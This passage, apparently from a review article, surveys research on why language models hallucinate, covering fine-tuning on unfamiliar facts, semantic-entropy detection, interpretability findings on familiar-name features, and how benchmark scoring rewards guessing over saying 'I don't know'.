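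In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first. The researchers' measure of incoherence for these games fell at first but ended at 4.63, slightly above its starting value of 4.48. The theory predicts a decrease only in the long run, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts it.

These are small models playing artificial games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers indirect evidence from language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a move on a grid. The researchers stopped the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence. One version stated that the model's second choice was the correct move, another supported its first choice, and a neutral version named no move. The sentence favouring the second choice shifted the model's preference, and comparison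 with the neutral version suggests that its meaning mattered more than the mere addition of text. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning.

You would expect this if a model treats claims in its own reasoning as evidence. But the researchers wrote the sentence and presented it as the result of a second look at the grid. An error the model makes itself might have a smaller effect, or a larger one if the model then builds an argument around it.

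### Learning to guess during fine-tuning

Imitation continues in post-training, when developers fine-tune a base model on questions paired with good answers. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that this step teaches models to make things up. The Decoder reports two of his examples. If a base model has already learned that Star Wars is science fiction, training it on a question about the film's genre teaches it to give answers it has learned. But if it has never encountered "Solo", training it on a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches it to answer even when it lacks the information.

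The answer is correct in both cases, so checking the training data for errors wouldn't help. Schulman also described the reverse problem, in which training on wrong answers can teach a model to withhold information it has learned. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would fabricate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts that they haven't. He proposed using imitation to teach the model phrases that express uncertainty, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them.

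Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when a model trains on an answer it doesn't know, it can memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it can learn to produce plausible answers without knowledge, which applies to other questions too.

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, shows the opposite. In it, models trained by imitation hallucinated less than base models, and less than models that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model. An overall hallucination rate is also a poor test of Goldberg's argument, because the argument covers only questions that a model has to answer from memory. Goldberg expects imitation to work well when the answer is in a supplied text.

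Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model learns from answers it doesn't know. They suggest that a network can't easily tell unfamiliar questions apart, so it learns a single "blind guess" for all of them. The best guess has the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. Under log loss, that is their average target.

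The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of questions, changing only how they labelled the examples. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the base model did on it. The table shows what the fine-tuned models did as new questions became less familiar.

| Questions | Labels on unfamiliar training examples | Behaviour on unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|---|
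| Multiple choice (MMLU) | A, B, C and D equally often | Approached 25% for each letter |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Half B, half C | Approached 50% B and 50% C |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |

On familiar questions, the models still favoured the right answer. Another trivia model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of whether the questions were familiar, and it abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the subject. "I don't know" labels therefore teach a model when to abstain only if they are on questions the model itself can't answer.

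The results fit the average-target account closely, because changing the labels on unfamiliar examples changed the model's guess in the predicted direction. They provide little evidence about questions on which a model has only partial knowledge, and Kang and colleagues do not resolve that case.

They also replaced log loss with rewards. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its average reward is

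$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. In one version, abstaining also scored −3, so any answer with some chance of being right was better than abstaining. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, so an answer was worthwhile only if its chance of being right was above 0.6. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version guessed more and the model trained on the second abstained more. Neither version rewards matching frequencies, because always taking the option with the higher expected score earns the most points.

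Models that judge answers have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, to tell true answers from false ones. The reward models tended to rate unfamiliar answers as true when all the unfamiliar training examples were true, and as false when all of them were false. For longer texts, the researchers trained a cautious reward model on Llama 2's own answers, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. The next table shows the average share of stated facts that were true.

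| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

One of the plots was for *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show. The model trained only by imitation described a small, yellow, furry dog called Sam who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets. Across the examples Kang and colleagues give, the imitation model included about the same amount of detail however little it had learned about the subject, as we would expect if it copied confident wording and guessed the content.

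### New facts and damage to old ones

Gekhman and colleagues studied a different effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S, an older base model, and sorted questions by how often it answered them correctly. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing different examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data while keeping the dataset the same size.

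The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those it already knew. When the researchers stopped training at the point where results on separate questions were best, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. With longer training, the model eventually learned them all and did worse on new questions. A linear formula described the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

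$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. The researchers found a similar but weaker effect on types of question that weren't in the training data.

The model also got worse at answering questions about facts it had known well. When it was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the best-known questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after full training. If it had only learned to guess when it lacked an answer, it should still have got these questions right.

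Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the examples were unknown facts, and relabelled those facts as "I don't know". The last two columns of the table combine the reported accuracy with the share of questions the model answered.

| Labels on unknown facts | Training | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
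| Correct answers | Stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answers | Full | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | Full | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half and kept longer training from reducing accuracy. The model also gave fewer right answers, because it abstained on some questions it could have answered.

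In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations for the damage: the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman argued; it runs out of room for facts; or new facts interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these explanations, they fine-tuned models on invented facts about two kinds of names. Some resembled real names, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, and others were random strings of letters and digits.

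Models forgot more as the number of realistic names grew, but random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. After learning about Bergadena, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A general habit of guessing or a lack of capacity should do the same damage with either kind of name, so the difference is strong evidence that interference causes most of the lost knowledge.

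The study by Kaplan and colleagues is weaker evidence against Schulman's account. The researchers count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, so their measure leaves out questions about people and films the model never knew. A model could also learn to guess only when it sees a random string, since questions about such strings look unlike any others. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn habits tied to a certain kind of question.

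The remedies support the interference explanation. In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on well-known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Penalizing the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

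*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles interference more than guessing, since the model is repeating something it has just learned.

### Training only on what the model knows

If models learn to fabricate by imitating answers that contain facts they don't know, removing those facts from the training answers should reduce fabrication. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the base model Qwen3-4B, using 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims and has another model write five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the questions get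 an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The other model then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

The researchers compared this with three other methods. FLAME replaces the written answers with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. The table shows the results when each fine-tuned model wrote biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures and rounded.

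| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

UNIT gives the clearest support for Schulman's argument. Its model made about a third fewer unsupported claims than the one trained on the original answers. It refused just as rarely and made almost as many supported claims. Removing facts the base model probably hadn't learned therefore reduced fabrication without teaching the model to refuse. FLAME's failure is consistent with the argument, because a base model's own answers contain guesses, and training on them rewards guessing.

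Recall Rewrite had the largest effect, but much of it came from refusing to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious policy rather than better recall, since the number of supported claims also fell by half. The refusals were mostly justified, as nearly all of them were about subjects on which the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up. In a second test with a wider range of subjects, however, the model also refused to write about some well-known ones.

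## Do fabricated answers behave like samples from a mixture?

If a fabricated answer is one draw from a spread-out distribution, asking the same question again should usually produce a different answer. When the possible answers have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, two independent draws at temperature 1 agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. For a birthday the model hasn't learned, this probability is 1 in 365 if the model treats all 365 days as equally likely. In a calibrated model, answers that turn up in 30% of the draws should be right about 30% of the time.

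The spread should also be detectable in the network's activations. A demanding test is to use the activations before an answer's first word to predict how likely the whole answer is to be wrong. Detecting only the spread of the next token's probabilities would prove little, because the network always computes those from its activations.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector that samples ten answers to a question and measures how much they disagree. It groups answers that have the same meaning, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the probability distribution over these groups. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities or, if the model's probabilities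 aren't available, the fraction of the sampled answers that fall in the group.

One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose six of ten replies mean G12C, three mean G12D and one means G12V. Using shares of the draws, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

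The table compares this with two other cases. Every reply is worded differently, so entropy over exact wordings can't distinguish the cases.

| Ten differently worded replies | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same answer | 2.30 | 0 |
| Three answers, split six, three and one | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

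A score of 0.790 is better than it looks, because even a perfect sampler from a mixture would score below 1. An answer with a 60% share is wrong 40% of the time. If a calibrated model's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, ranking its answers by confidence would give an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. The comparison is rough because the maximum score depends on how the confidences are distributed.

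An adapted version of the method also works on longer texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

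Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean wrong answers that vary from draw to draw. They conclude that confabulations were a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle also detect errors the model repeats. That conclusion is reasonable for the 2023 models they tested, but the comparison doesn't show what share of errors vary.

### Does an answer's share match its accuracy?

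Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question and found that, for base models that answer directly, the share of replies giving the most common answer mostly matches how often that answer is right. The match was about as good for models with under a billion parameters as for much larger ones. This is the best quantitative support for the mixture account. But they tested only each question's most common answer, so their result doesn't show whether answers that appear in 3 of 50 replies are right 6% of the time.

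Post-trained models were typically overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained by imitation were better calibrated than a version also trained to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Of these three kinds of training, only training on preferred answers departs from log loss.

Disagreement among sampled answers can still be useful when a model is overconfident. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a model gives a 95% share to answers that are right 80% of the time, as long as less reliable answers get smaller shares. This is probably why semantic entropy worked on chat models.

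Writing out the reasoning can distort the shares in either direction. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on school maths, like the base models, but overconfident on competition-level problems. Disagreement among a reasoning model's answers therefore still carries some information, but you can't read an error rate directly from it.

### Questions with several good answers

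High semantic entropy doesn't always mean that a model lacks a fact. Ten replies to "Name a French city" may name ten different cities and all be right. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate doubt caused by limited information from variety in the text itself. Their test questions mostly avoid this problem by having a single reference answer, but it still arose with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1998" in some draws and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

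They mention mutual information as a possible replacement for entropy, because it would measure only the doubt that comes from not knowing the fact. Telling the model what another writer answered is one way to estimate it. If that writer gave 3 July as someone's birthday, the next writer will probably give 3 July too, because both rely on the same fact. If the writer named Lyon as a French city, the next writer's choice hardly changes. With 365 equally likely dates and accurate writers, the mutual information between two answers is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, while for the cities it is close to zero. The test's weakness is that a language model may repeat a date simply because the prompt contains it.

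Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, separate doubt about the answer from variety in its wording. They add up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, where the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral, these tokens had a total probability of 0.50, but the likeliest of them, "Saint", had only 0.24. Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, which had 0.31. The model gave the right answer more probability than this wrong one, but greedy decoding missed it because it compares individual tokens instead of meanings. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can help explain errors but can't detect them in use.

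### Errors that a model repeats

A calibrated model should rarely give the same wrong answer every time. If an answer has probability $q$, eight draws at temperature 1 all give it with probability $q^8$, and it is wrong with probability $1-q$. The product

$$q^8(1-q)$$

is largest at $q = 8/9$, where it is 4.3%. Such a model would therefore be unanimously wrong on at most about 4.3% of questions.

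*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports higher figures for FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer in all eight draws on 19% of questions, Gemma-2-9B on 14% and Llama-3.1-8B on 5%. But these draws used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and there is only one alternative, the temperature raises that probability to just over 0.80, and the cut-off then removes the alternative. All eight draws agree, although a calibrated model would be wrong in 27% of such cases. Because the sampling settings can hide this much uncertainty, we can't conclude from these figures that the models' own distributions were narrow.

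*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers picked questions that a model answered correctly in every attempt, then changed the surrounding prompt and collected the errors this caused. One new prompt sounded like a child asking for help with a school project, and another described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold.

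These confident errors also tended to recur. On trivia, 27% of the confident errors that Llama-3.1-8B made under at least one of the two prompts occurred under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Independent draws from a broad distribution wouldn't produce this pattern.

Imitating a weak student explains very little of the errors reported in *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025). On the mixture account, a prompt about a weak student gives more weight to writers who make mistakes, so a wrong answer could be a good prediction of what Bob would write. But *HACK* also used prompts that asked for accurate, factual answers. On trivia questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly six times out of six, it made errors on 4.0% with these prompts and 4.2% with the prompt about Bob. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its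 answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

*HACK* also tested whether the right answers were still available in the models. The researchers added the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers to the model's activations. This corrected 13 to 21% of errors on trivia questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5 to 7% of errors on questions they had always got wrong, so at least some of the confident errors were failures to retrieve a fact rather than guesses about a missing one.

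Post-training appears to make wrong answers more concentrated. Yeom and colleagues looked at errors where the model gave substantial probability to the right answer but chose a different first token. In Qwen chat models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed at about 0.30.

### Copied falsehoods and miscounted letters

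If a model repeats a misconception as often as the writers of its training text do, say 95% of the time, and there is one alternative answer, the semantic entropy is only 0.20 nats. The mixture account predicts both this error and that repeated draws won't reveal it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to detect such errors. Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that make models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

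Activations may help detect false answers where disagreement doesn't. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations, attention patterns and token probabilities of six models as they answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. In English, the best model's classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, and the next best 0.72. Accuracy fell when they trained a classifier in English and tested it in Arabic, or the reverse. The English test had only about 190 questions, and a classifier could do well by recognising trick questions instead of false answers.

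Counting errors show the opposite mismatch, since the answers vary although no fact is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The question determines the answer, so an ideal predictor would assign it all the probability. A network that can't use a word's spelling may instead average over words it can't distinguish, much as the trigram model averaged over "his" and "her". Its sampled answers then vary, as they would for an unlearned birthday, so we can't tell from the variation whether the training data lacked the answer or the network failed to work it out.

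### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, explain fabrication differently. In their account, a chat model by default declines to answer questions about unfamiliar names, and a signal that a name is familiar switches this default off. The model fabricates an answer when the signal is active but the model lacks the particular fact.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them. One feature was active almost only on names it could recall facts about, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on unfamiliar names, such as the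 invented Wilson Brown and *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers found both features in the base model, then changed them in the chat model. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and a question about a famous player. Removing the model's ability to produce this feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made a model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. The features therefore influence whether the model answers, although the effects were weaker in larger models.

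*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, the model may recognize the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy well enough to suppress a refusal, even when it hasn't learned the detail in question. The signal also doesn't depend on the model's facts being right. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that tests these features in several languages, reports that Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and that changing the features still affected its answers.

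This account mostly complements the mixture account. The familiar-name signal affects whether the model answers, while the mixture describes which answer it gives if it does. The signal would be useful even in a base model that doesn't refuse questions, because log loss rewards a network for concentrating its probability when it can recall a fact and spreading it out when it can't. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unfamiliar-name feature reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network, which makes it harder to extract facts about it. Post-training could then have linked this existing signal to refusal.

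In the interpretability account, fabrication comes from a mistaken signal, so a better signal would prevent it. In the mixture account, a base model would guess even with a perfect signal, because the text it learned from rarely contains "I don't know". One test would be to strengthen the familiar-name feature when the model is asked about an invented person, and sample many answers. Widely varying answers would mean that the signal only lets the model answer, with the content drawn from a mixture, while consistent answers would mean that the signal also shapes the content.

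Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty can be detected before an answer begins. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". The network's activations therefore contain some information about likely errors before it writes anything, but an AUROC of 0.73 is much too low for the feature to be a reliable warning.

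### How wrong answers divide

Several studies from 2026 use different tests to estimate how often a model gets a question wrong even though it had the answer in some sense. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, checked whether any rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer. Yeom and colleagues checked whether the first tokens of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, showed models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact and checked whether they could supply it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates and tested the two underlying facts separately.

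| Study | Models | Wrong answers where the model passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | 62% |
| Yeom and colleagues | Nine Qwen and Llama chat models | 16–47%, rising with size |
| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Over 70% |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% at high reasoning effort, 61% at low |

The 62% figure probably includes many draws from a mixture. One right answer among all the attempts was enough to pass, and the typical question in this group got a right answer on only 13 to 17% of rephrasings. An answer with a 15% chance on each draw appears at least once in ten independent draws 80% of the time. Ten random guesses among 365 dates would include the right one only 2.7% of the time, so such a question would usually end up in the group that no attempt corrected. Neither group therefore corresponds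 to samples from a mixture. Kim and colleagues call the uncorrected group confabulations, although Farquhar and colleagues use the word for answers that vary.

Their more useful results come from inviting the models to say "I don't know." Without the invitation, for 36% of wrong answers, the model neither answered correctly nor expressed doubt in any attempt. With it, that share fell to 4%, while the share in which the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The models therefore had some signal that they didn't know the answer to most of these questions, although one hedged reply among many attempts was enough to count. Detectors that rely on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the remaining 4%.

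Yeom and colleagues' upper figure is probably too high. In about 80% of their cases, the model began with a token that fitted the right answer and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" includes every name that starts with Adam, so it is weak evidence of how much probability the model gave to "Adam Smith". The clearer cases, in which the model produced a wrong first token despite giving substantial probability to correct first tokens, made up 3 to 10% of wrong answers.

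Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly more often when one of the two facts was missing from its knowledge, but it also made errors when neither was missing. At high reasoning effort, the error rate was 27.7% with one fact missing and 2.6% with none missing. At low effort, the rates were 39.9% and 19.0%. Extra reasoning reduced the error rate by a larger proportion when no fact was missing.

Calderon and colleagues make the strongest case that missing facts have become a minor cause of error, at least for the kind of fact they tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts in their original context. Without reasoning, though, they failed to reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. To count as reliable, a model had to get four versions of a question right, two of them reversed. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had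 stored but couldn't recall directly. Missing facts were much more common in the smaller Gemma 3 models, where the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

A stored fact can still act like a hidden variable if the network can't retrieve it from the question. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but could directly recall only 63% and 85% of those. Rarity therefore affected recall more than storage. But everything in this benchmark appears in Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training. The benchmark has no facts like a private person's birthday, which the network may not have stored at all.

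## How grading and reward change the matched distribution

Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Much of post-training removes that incentive because it scores finished answers instead of probabilities. A common rule for questions with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The best policy under this rule is to give the most likely answer every time and never abstain.

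### From matching to maximising

Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives answer $i$, and $d_i$ the probability that this answer is right. The average reward is $\sum_i q_i d_i$, which is the model's accuracy. In the 70/30 case, this is 0.70 if the model always gives the more likely answer (maximising) and 0.58 if it gives each answer with the probability that it is right (matching).

Training moves the network's settings in the direction that improves the score fastest, written with the symbol $\nabla$. For log loss and for the reward, these directions are

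$$\sum_i d_i\,\nabla \ln q_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i q_i\,d_i\,\nabla \ln q_i$$

The only difference is the factor $q_i$. The model is rewarded only for answers it samples, so training reinforces an answer more if the model already gives it often. The pushes towards the two answers cancel at 0.7 and 0.3 under log loss, but not under the reward. With the reward, the push on an answer's score in the softmax is its probability times its reward minus the average reward. For the more likely answer, that is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.58) = 0.084, and it reaches zero only when the answer has a probability of 1.

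*SanSi* (2026), which describes a small model that picks from a set of options, concludes that such a reward trains the model's answer but not the probability it assigns. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. The reward does make the model more accurate, but asking it again no longer reveals the 30% doubt.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

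If a model hasn't learned someone's birthday, any date it guesses has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally in their 2025 paper that when only right answers score, abstaining is never the best response, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right. This result explains why a model may keep guessing after later training, while their "Is it valid?" bound explains why the base model guesses in the first place.

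The direct pressure against abstaining varies a lot between questions. Suppose a model abstains 10% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that is right 70% of the time. The pressure against "I don't know" is then 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.063. It is about 250 times weaker for a birthday the model hasn't learned, because guesses are almost never right. If reward training makes a model stop abstaining on birthdays, the change probably comes mostly from training on questions where guesses are often right.

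Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, create the same incentive. Of the ten they examined from four popular leaderboards, nine give no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fabrication. Several of the ten use language models as judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers and so slightly raise the expected score for bluffing.

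The survey is small, and it shows what the tests reward but not how much they influence training. Kalai and colleagues say, plausibly, that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they don't test whether changing a benchmark changes later models.

Their 2026 paper shows how much accuracy can hide a difference in behaviour. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions unchanged in one condition, and in the other they added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

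| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. The instruction raised the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right by about 6, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct. By comparison, 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction were right. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions where it was less likely to be right, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to make it fabricate answers to them.

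### Stating a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a threshold $t$, tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its average score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Kang and colleagues used a rule of this kind, with a threshold of 0.6, in the version of their reward that gave 0 for abstaining.

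The next table shows how the best policy changes with the objective, although the model's information stays the same.

| Objective | Two answers, 70% and 30% | Unlearned birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on text that always gives an answer | Each answer at its own frequency | Each date at 1/365 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | Always the likelier answer | Any date |
| Threshold 0.5 (an error costs 1) | Always the likelier answer | "I don't know" |
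| Threshold 0.75 (an error costs 3) | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The American SAT once had penalties for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have used them too. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in each question, and they want it used in mainstream benchmarks instead of in separate tests for hallucination, which few developers treat as a priority. When the penalty isn't stated, how cautious a model should be depends on a number it hasn't been given. Stating the penalty makes one policy best at every threshold $t$, which is to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

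There are good objections to this rule, some of which Kalai and colleagues raise. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. The rule treats all errors as equally bad, though a wrong load limit for a lift matters more than a wrong acronym. It also doesn't account for a hedged reply or a question back to the user, which is what the emergency-number example calls for. And a model can apply a threshold properly only if it estimates its own accuracy well.

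### A test with four leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They stated the rule equivalently as partial credit for abstaining and converted the results to penalties. They also tried a simple safeguard: having the model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The first three columns of numbers below come from the ordinary questions. The rest show the average score when a model loses 1 point for each error.

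| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Score, rule unstated | Score, rule stated | Stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, most of all Grok 4, which had almost never abstained. So these models could already adjust somewhat to the stakes, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

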